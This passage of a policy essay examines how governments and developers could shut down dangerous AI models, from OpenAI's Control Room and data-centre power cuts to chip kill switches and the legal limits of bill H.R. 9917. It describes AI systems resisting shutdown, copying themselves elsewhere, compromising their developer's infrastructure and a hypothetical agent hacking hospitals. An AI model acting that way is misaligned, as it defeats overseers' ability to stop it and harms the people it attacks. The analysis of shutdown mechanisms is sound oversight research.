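Officials should not always follow the steps in order, because most of them can be applied narrowly or broadly. Shutting down a popular model at step 3 could disrupt hundreds of millions of people, while switching off a single rack of servers at step 4 might affect only the firm that rents it. The least disruptive measure depends on where the harmful copy is running, so officials who lack good information about its location are likely to issue an unnecessarily broad order.

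The steps can also fail together. A capable system might resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The cases where they suggest a power cut might help therefore involve a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

### A model that only its developer runs

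Developers can stop a hosted model quickly because every request passes through servers they control. OpenAI built a system called Control Room to do this for its research models. Each research job needs permission to use a model. When monitors or staff stop a job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the servers reject its next request.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each request afresh, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

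If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers reject all requests that depend on it. This protects against a problem that OpenAI has already had. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An attack that disabled Control Room would now stop the models instead of freeing them. However, an ordinary fault can also halt OpenAI's research. A developer might accept that risk in a laboratory but not for a service that hospitals use.

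The 35-second figure covers research jobs, including all those involving frontier models. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system. The company says it can take models offline there too, but 凤凰网 does not report how long that takes. The best evidence of how quickly a public model can be taken offline is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 on the evening it received the Commerce Department's letter. Anthropic probably spent most of the time between the letter and the withdrawal reading the order and deciding how to comply.

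A government order could stop a model the same day if only its developer runs it and the developer cooperates. Stopping the model would not undo harm it had already done, and might not stop ordinary programs it had started on other computers, which may not need the model to run.

### A licensed copy on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the harder case with an imaginary mid-sized firm. The firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies house their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the model's original developer cannot operate the finished agent or the servers.

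Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Cancelling the agent's known accounts does not stop it because nobody has a complete list of its accounts, and the developer has no off switch.

AI developers already supply copies of their models that they cannot turn off, such as the version of Claude that the Pentagon ran. A developer could require a remote shutdown function in its licences, but many customers would refuse to depend on a system that another company could disable.

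In the imaginary case, the firm could still switch off the agent within minutes once it believed the evidence, and the data centre operator could cut power or network access to the firm's racks. OpenAI distinguishes developers from the companies that host models and those that offer them to users, and wants governments to make each of them secure the systems it controls. A shutdown duty would work best if it likewise made each company responsible for shutting down the systems it controls. H.R. 9917 would probably not cover this firm because of the bill's revenue threshold.

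If neither party will act, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within a day. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The government still needs evidence and must identify a law that the firm is breaking. Such a law should not be hard to find if the firm's agent is hacking into hospitals.

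The takedown of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, is an encouraging precedent. In April 2011, a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department and the FBI replace the servers behind the Coreflood botnet and tell the malicious program on infected computers to stop. The court moved quickly, but Coreflood had been around for almost ten years. Finding the system and preparing the case can take far longer than getting a court order.

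### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop every copy. Officials could order a website to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and those orders might take effect within days. They would reduce the number of new users and make the model less convenient to use, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights and owned suitable computers could still run it.

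Model weights can spread quickly even when the developer doesn't publish them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted them on an online forum as a file-sharing download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this did not recover the ones people had already saved.

A private operator may need little equipment to run a large AI model. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (8 × 141), enough to hold them. DeepSeek used 2,048 accelerators to train the model on which R1 is based. Officials could look for training sites of that size, but a running copy might occupy one server among thousands in an ordinary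 building.

| Type of model | Who can stop it | Likely speed | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served only by its developer | Developer | Under a minute for OpenAI's research jobs; hours for a public model under an order | Stolen copies and harm already done |
| Licensed copy on other servers | Firm running it or data centre operator | Minutes if they cooperate; days or longer through a court | Other licensed copies and access the agent has gained elsewhere |
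| Published weights | Each operator, for its own copy | Days to remove the main public sources; no limit for the rest | An unknown number of private copies |

Apart from the 35 seconds and Anthropic's few hours, these times are rough estimates. All of them are counted from when somebody decides to act. A government that allows a frontier model's weights to be published should assume that it cannot reverse the decision. That is a reason to test such models before release, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits of publication outweigh the loss of control.

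### Cutting the electricity

Cutting grid power to a data centre would not necessarily stop an AI system running there, because data centres have backup power for grid failures. Batteries take over immediately and last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or more and can have more delivered. Some do not depend fully on the grid. xAI, for instance, ran its first Memphis data centre partly on its own gas turbines.

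Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In a well-known incident in Northern Virginia in July 2024, a transmission line fault caused brief voltage drops, and about 60 data centres automatically switched to their own power. Demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts almost at once, and grid operators had to reduce generation to keep voltages safe. Cutting power to data centres could therefore endanger the grid without stopping the AI system.

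For a grid cut to work, the data centre operator would also have to turn off the generators, and an operator willing to do that could have switched off the right servers instead. Officials would therefore be most tempted to disconnect a site when its operator refuses to help, which is also when disconnection is least likely to work. Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

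The law also makes it difficult to cut off an AI system's electricity. States mostly regulate the supply of electricity to customers, and a utility normally has to serve anyone who pays and follows its approved terms. Those terms let it disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. They were not written to cover rogue software, and a utility that interpreted them that broadly could face lawsuits from every business in the building. A state regulator or governor might order the disconnection, but their emergency powers differ from state to state.

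The federal government has two emergency powers over the grid, and neither clearly allows it to cut off power to an AI data centre. One of them, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Department order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity in wartime or an emergency. The emergencies it lists are mainly shortages of power, fuel or equipment, followed by "other causes". Government lawyers could argue that an AI incident is one of those other causes, but they would also have to argue that a power to order the delivery of electricity includes a power to withhold it from one customer. In January 2026 the department used the section for nearly the opposite purpose, allowing the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres during a winter storm.

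Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better if an AI system is attacking the grid itself. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic act that threatens devices the grid relies on. The Energy Secretary can then order measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability for up to 15 days, and the president can renew the emergency. It is debatable whether an AI system acting on its own commits a "malicious act". The section probably would not cover an agent that stole from hospitals but did not attack the grid.

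Texas has come closest to building a physical off switch for data centres. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires new sites that use at least 75 megawatts to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their demand during a severe power shortage. Most large AI data centres would exceed that threshold. Texas could therefore disconnect some data centres remotely, but it has no clear legal authority to base that decision on what their computers are doing.

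### Location checks and shutdown functions in chips

Some researchers want to build the controls into the AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible controls at data centres, including chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.

Location checks are the most developed of these ideas. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away (200 × 10 / 2). Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. Checks from several servers narrow down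 the chip's location.

This could help officials find smuggled chips. It would not reveal which model a chip was running, and it would add almost nothing for a chip in a known data centre. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way.

A chip could be designed to obey a remote command to stop, or to need a digital licence that expires unless somebody renews it. An expiring licence would work even if the chip lost its internet connection, but if licences lasted 30 days, a chip could run for almost 30 days after officials decided to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but make it more likely that a failure in the renewal system would shut down chips that hospitals and banks rely on. A remote command would be faster, but an attacker might learn to send it.

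No major AI accelerator is publicly known to have a shutdown function that a government can operate. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Even if manufacturers began adding kill switches to new chips, the millions of accelerators already in use would remain. New software might add location checks to some of them, but a shutdown function that an owner could not remove would probably require new hardware.

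The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips subject to export controls and have officials study further security functions. It would not by itself give the government a switch to turn chips off. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it first.

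Even a modest requirement meant to keep American chips away from unauthorized users could persuade some foreign customers to buy chips from elsewhere, which the US government could not control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### Checking that the system has stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask in advance how they will verify that a measure has worked. For a hosted model, the developer can check its records for further requests. In the leased-server example, investigators would have to search a few hundred organisations for accounts the agent had created, because a quiet network could mean that the agent had stopped or that it was waiting. The servers would be valuable evidence, so wiping them immediately could make the rest of the search harder.

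Stopping a program once may not be enough either. The FBI's command stopped the malicious program Coreflood but did not remove it, so it started again whenever an infected computer restarted. The government's replacement servers had to keep repeating the command while the owners cleaned their machines.

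## Would government shutdown powers protect people or endanger them?

### The case for the powers

A company that can stop its model may not want to. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells a leading model, has said, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day and has a 1% chance each day of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 million a day, so the public would be better off without the model. But the developer might keep it running, because it may never have to pay for the damage. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that proving what caused a harm is very complicated when a model, a customer's data and the customer's oversight all played a part.

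Developers have stopped AI systems voluntarily, as OpenAI did in July and September, but those were research models with no paying customers. Fable 5 is the closest thing to a commercial test, but the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to withdraw it or never got a fair chance to.

Supporters also argue that only a government can act for people harmed by an AI model they don't control. A hospital under attack from a company's model can't switch it off, and a lawsuit would come too late. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says the government must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if outside testers find an unacceptable risk from cyberattacks,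 biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could worsen the other three. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely control AI without checks from the other.

The third argument is that officials will act in an emergency anyway, so Congress should decide in advance how. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds that the government probably had no clear and immediate legal way to stop Americans from using the two models, so it used a law that treats people differently by nationality. Some of the order's critics, including Rozenshtein and the Cato Institute (2026), agree that Congress should act.

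This is probably the best of the three arguments, but it only partly applies to Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), because officials could still use the export rules instead of the bill's new procedure. Congress could prevent this by making that procedure the only way to order a commercial model offline.

### Could attackers use the switch?

Security experts have distrusted government-mandated access to technology since the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators decrypt them with keys held by two government agencies. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop callers from sending a fake block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, then make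 an encrypted call that investigators could not decrypt. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so finding a block that passed took about 42 minutes on his equipment.

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users block the government's access, though people often cite Clipper as proof that a back door lets criminals in. A mandatory control on AI may likewise fail against the people most determined to defeat it.

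The Salt Typhoon case is better evidence of the danger from intruders. In 2024 officials discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US phone companies. The hackers copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires phone companies to be able to carry out. They also stole many customers' call records, so the wiretap systems were not their only target. But those systems gave them unusually valuable information in one place.

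Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip in August 2025 to argue against kill switches in chips. He called such switches a gift to hackers and said that a permanent control in hardware would be a flaw its owner could not remove. He distinguished this from software for finding or wiping a phone, which the owner chooses to use. Nvidia would lose sales if foreign customers feared a switch, but Reber's argument is sound. An attacker who learned to operate a switch in millions of chips could shut down banks and hospitals in many countries at once, and the manufacturer might be unable to repair the chips remotely.

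The objection is much weaker against a hosted model, which its developer can already turn off. Under H.R. 9917, the government would send the developer an order but would get no access to its servers. An intruder who took over the controls could interrupt the service, but the developer could restore it later, whereas the phone companies could not recover stolen call records. The bill would also have the Department of Homeland Security publish its voluntary shutdown standards online, where attackers could read them, so the department should leave out the technical details.

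The attacker could also be the AI system itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue system that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. The article dismisses kill switch bills as a response to science fiction, but models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July. Developers should therefore keep shutdown controls on separate systems that the model can't reach.

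### What would happen to hospitals and utilities?

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls. A shutdown order against a widely used model could have similar effects if hospitals and utilities relied on it.

The bill before the US House of Representatives would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules about what companies must be able to do, but it does not repeat that requirement for shutdown orders. An order would have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could lead an official to focus on the danger from the model and overlook the danger of stopping it.

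Supporters can answer that a hospital needs a backup anyway, because a model may fail without any government order. An earlier version of the same model would often be an adequate backup. According to TechTarget, some businesses are already asking AI suppliers for contracts that let them stop a system themselves. Such a right is useful only to a business that can manage without the system for a while.

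Shutdowns can do harm even with a backup, and officials would have good reasons to order some that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs $100 million and would prevent an attack that would do $5 billion of damage. The order is worth giving if the chance of an attack is above 2% (100 / 5,000). If the chance is just above 2%, about 49 out of 50 such orders would prevent nothing. A reasonable shutdown policy may therefore hurt many people for no visible benefit, so it is important to limit how long each order lasts.

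### Would officials punish critics and favour rivals?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows this danger is real. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found retaliation largely because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump had tied the penalties to the company's public statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". When the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

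Few companies would have such good evidence, because a more careful official could write a technical order that never mentions the criticism. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic and found "ample support" for the department's fears, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

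H.R. 9917 would limit this risk by restricting orders to four kinds of incident, but one of them, "loss of control", could include a model that disobeys its operator in any "high-stakes context". The California court accepted that language models in general can produce answers their developers did not intend. Several developers might therefore have a qualifying incident in the same month, and the Secretary could choose which of them to shut down.

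Officials might also favour a rival without meaning to. The June order, for example, followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's competitors. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government can now stop an American model whenever anyone reports one. An independent test of several models would help, because if the leading models all had the same weakness, officials would have to restrict all of them or explain why they had chosen one.

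Strict rules could also protect the companies that propose them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's proposal applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The accusation is only partly fair, because most start-ups would be exempt, but a growing competitor would have to meet the full rules just as it began to challenge the leaders.

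### Would companies report fewer dangers?

H.R. 9917 would require a developer to report incidents, and a report of concealment or loss of control could be enough for the Secretary to order a shutdown. The developer's managers would have a reason to describe an alarming event as an ordinary fault, and could avoid keeping records that might reveal it. The bill would let the department consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine, but a company that reported an incident could still lose its product.

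Aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. AI companies could have a similar system for mistakes that have not hurt anyone. But the government could not promise to leave a dangerous model running, because that would defeat the purpose of the law.

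Employees and outside researchers would make dangers harder to hide. Anthropic (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels and a ban on retaliation against workers who report safety problems. H.R. 9917 contains neither. A manager who expects a colleague or customer to tell the government about a danger is more likely to report it first, especially if the government usually restricts only the dangerous ability and lets the rest of the product keep running.

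### Would allies stop relying on American models?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June order taught foreign governments and businesses to see American AI as a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. The Japanese developer Sakana promised customers frontier ability without the risk of export controls. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) called for the country to build its own AI.

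These reactions do not show how many customers left. Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, so the order could at most have helped its marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the OpenRouter service in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. They published this less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise probably came before it. Low prices are a likelier explanation.

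Christakis rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe with a kill switch. He says officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. But he criticises the directive's secrecy and the lack of notice to allies. He also criticises the use of nationality to decide who was dangerous, a test that cut off a French expert defending a hospital but not an American cybercriminal.

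A law that treated users alike and required notice to allied governments would remove some of this resentment. But foreign customers would still depend on a decision they could not influence. If they switched to downloadable models, no government or developer could turn off their copies remotely, so careless use of a shutdown power could leave more AI systems beyond its reach.

### Is a model's output protected speech?

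The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech, and courts have not settled how far it protects AI. The best-known case about computer code is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained his speech. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

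*Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code, which programmers can read, is a form of speech, but they have also let the government regulate what a program does. A model's weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody can learn the developer's ideas by reading billions of numbers. A developer's best argument may be that the weights let people receive the model's answers.

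In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects those answers because people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits. EFF, a digital rights group, says a chatbot's answer also reflects its user's instructions. EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm.

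A federal judge in Florida was more doubtful in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot heavily. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the Florida decision with one in which a Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive.

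Bartholdi and EFF have the better argument when a chatbot answers ordinary questions. If a president could ban a chatbot for criticising the government, the public would lose information, regardless of how the chatbot produced it. But the First Amendment should rarely protect a model that breaks into a hospital's computers, because the model is not expressing an opinion.

### When would a shutdown be a prior restraint?

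A prior restraint is a government ban that blocks speech before publication. American courts almost always reject them. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges close newspapers for publishing scandal. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

An order to shut down a model would prevent all its future answers, but that alone might not make it a prior restraint. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop where prostitution took place, because the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. An order against a model that was attacking computers would resemble that case, while an order prompted by a model's political answers would resemble the newspaper case. Fable 5 falls between the two, because officials feared that its answers would help people carry out attacks.

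A smaller intervention can do more harm to free speech than a complete shutdown. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend any user the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the product's terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions if they were proportionate. A president who shut down a popular model would face millions of angry users, but few people might notice if one journalist lost an account. The bill lets the company appeal but gives the journalist no way to do so.

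In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that officials could briefly hold back a film, but had to go to court quickly and prove that the law did not protect it. H.R. 9917 reverses this by making the company start the court case. Congress should at least use the 1965 rule when an order depends on what a model tells people.

### What hearing would a company get?

Constitutional due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something important. Courts decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing the company's potential loss, the risk of a mistake that better procedure could prevent, and the burden on the government.

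The Pentagon case shows how useful a company's reply can be. In its memo, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic had no way to do this, and could have explained that in a short letter if the Pentagon had asked. The California court held that, except in a real emergency, officials must disclose their unclassified evidence and allow a written response before labeling a company a security risk.

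An AI system actively attacking hospitals would be such an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous coal mines before a hearing. The inspectors had to apply specific standards, and mine owners who requested temporary relief could get an answer within five days.

H.R. 9917 also gives the Secretary five days to reconsider an order, but it treats a failure to respond as a refusal and does not expressly let the company see the evidence. Courts might require that access anyway, but a company shouldn't have to win a constitutional case to find out why its product is offline. Congress could require the Secretary to send an unclassified summary with the order and hold a hearing within a few days.

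### Would the government have to pay?

The government would probably not owe a developer compensation if it only ordered the developer to stop its model. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines so that their workers and equipment could produce metals the armed forces needed. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In 2002 it ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A developer that lost a few weeks of sales would have a weak claim, and its customers would usually have an even weaker one.

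H.R. 9917 offers no compensation either. A law could require the government to compensate a company if a court later found the order unlawful, and to cover emergency costs for hospitals and utilities whatever the court decided. The money should come from general public funds, because the Secretary might hesitate to stop a dangerous model if it came from the department's own budget.

### Which safeguards would help?

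Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches remain dangerously unclear about who would use them, what they would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 names the official responsible but leaves out several other protections.

| Safeguard | In H.R. 9917? | What it would help prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
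| Defined trigger | Yes, but "loss of control" is broad | Orders against critics or over minor flaws | Officials could stretch the definition |
| Narrowest effective action | Partly: "proportionate", but not the least disruptive | Unnecessary loss of service | Officials could target individual users |
| Independent technical finding | No | Mistakes and favouritism | Testers could lack time or access |
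| Automatic expiry | No | Long shutdowns after a mistake | Officials could keep renewing the order |
| Rapid court review | Partly: a court can hear the case, but has no deadline | Unlawful orders | Judges might defer to security officials |
| Public reporting | Partly: a report to Congress, with no deadline | Secret abuse | Officials could classify the evidence |
| Exemptions for essential services | No | Harm to hospitals and utilities | The exempt copy could be the dangerous one |

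Anthropic's framework suggests some good ways to fill the gaps. The agency would normally have to sue before it could restrict a model, and could act only on listed violations. In an emergency it could impose a temporary measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

The violations Anthropic lists depend mostly on published risk reports and outside evaluations, so they are better suited to deciding on a new release than to responding to an attack that began an hour ago. One answer is to let the Secretary stop a model immediately for, say, 72 hours. To extend the order, the government would need a judge's approval and a finding from technical experts who did not work for the department or a competitor. Each renewal would need new evidence, because India's experience with internet shutdowns shows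 that officials can turn short orders into a long shutdown.

An independent panel of experts would need agreed tests. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Without such standards, the panel might just repeat the argument between the company and the government.

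Exemptions for essential services should be short and depend on whether each service's copy of the model is safe. A hospital might need a model for another day while it switches to a backup, but it should not keep using one that is altering patients' records. Government offices should lose access on the same terms as everyone else, which did not happen in Iran's long internet shutdown.

With these changes, a shutdown law would probably protect people better than the powers officials can improvise now. H.R. 9917 as drafted is harder to defend, because one official could keep a model offline indefinitely without an independent finding.

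None of these safeguards would apply when officials merely asked a company to restrict a model, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A strict law could encourage officials to rely on private pressure, since an informal request would require neither evidence nor a judge's review. Congress could require officials to record each request and disclose it within a few weeks, but companies that depended on the government's goodwill might still struggle to refuse.
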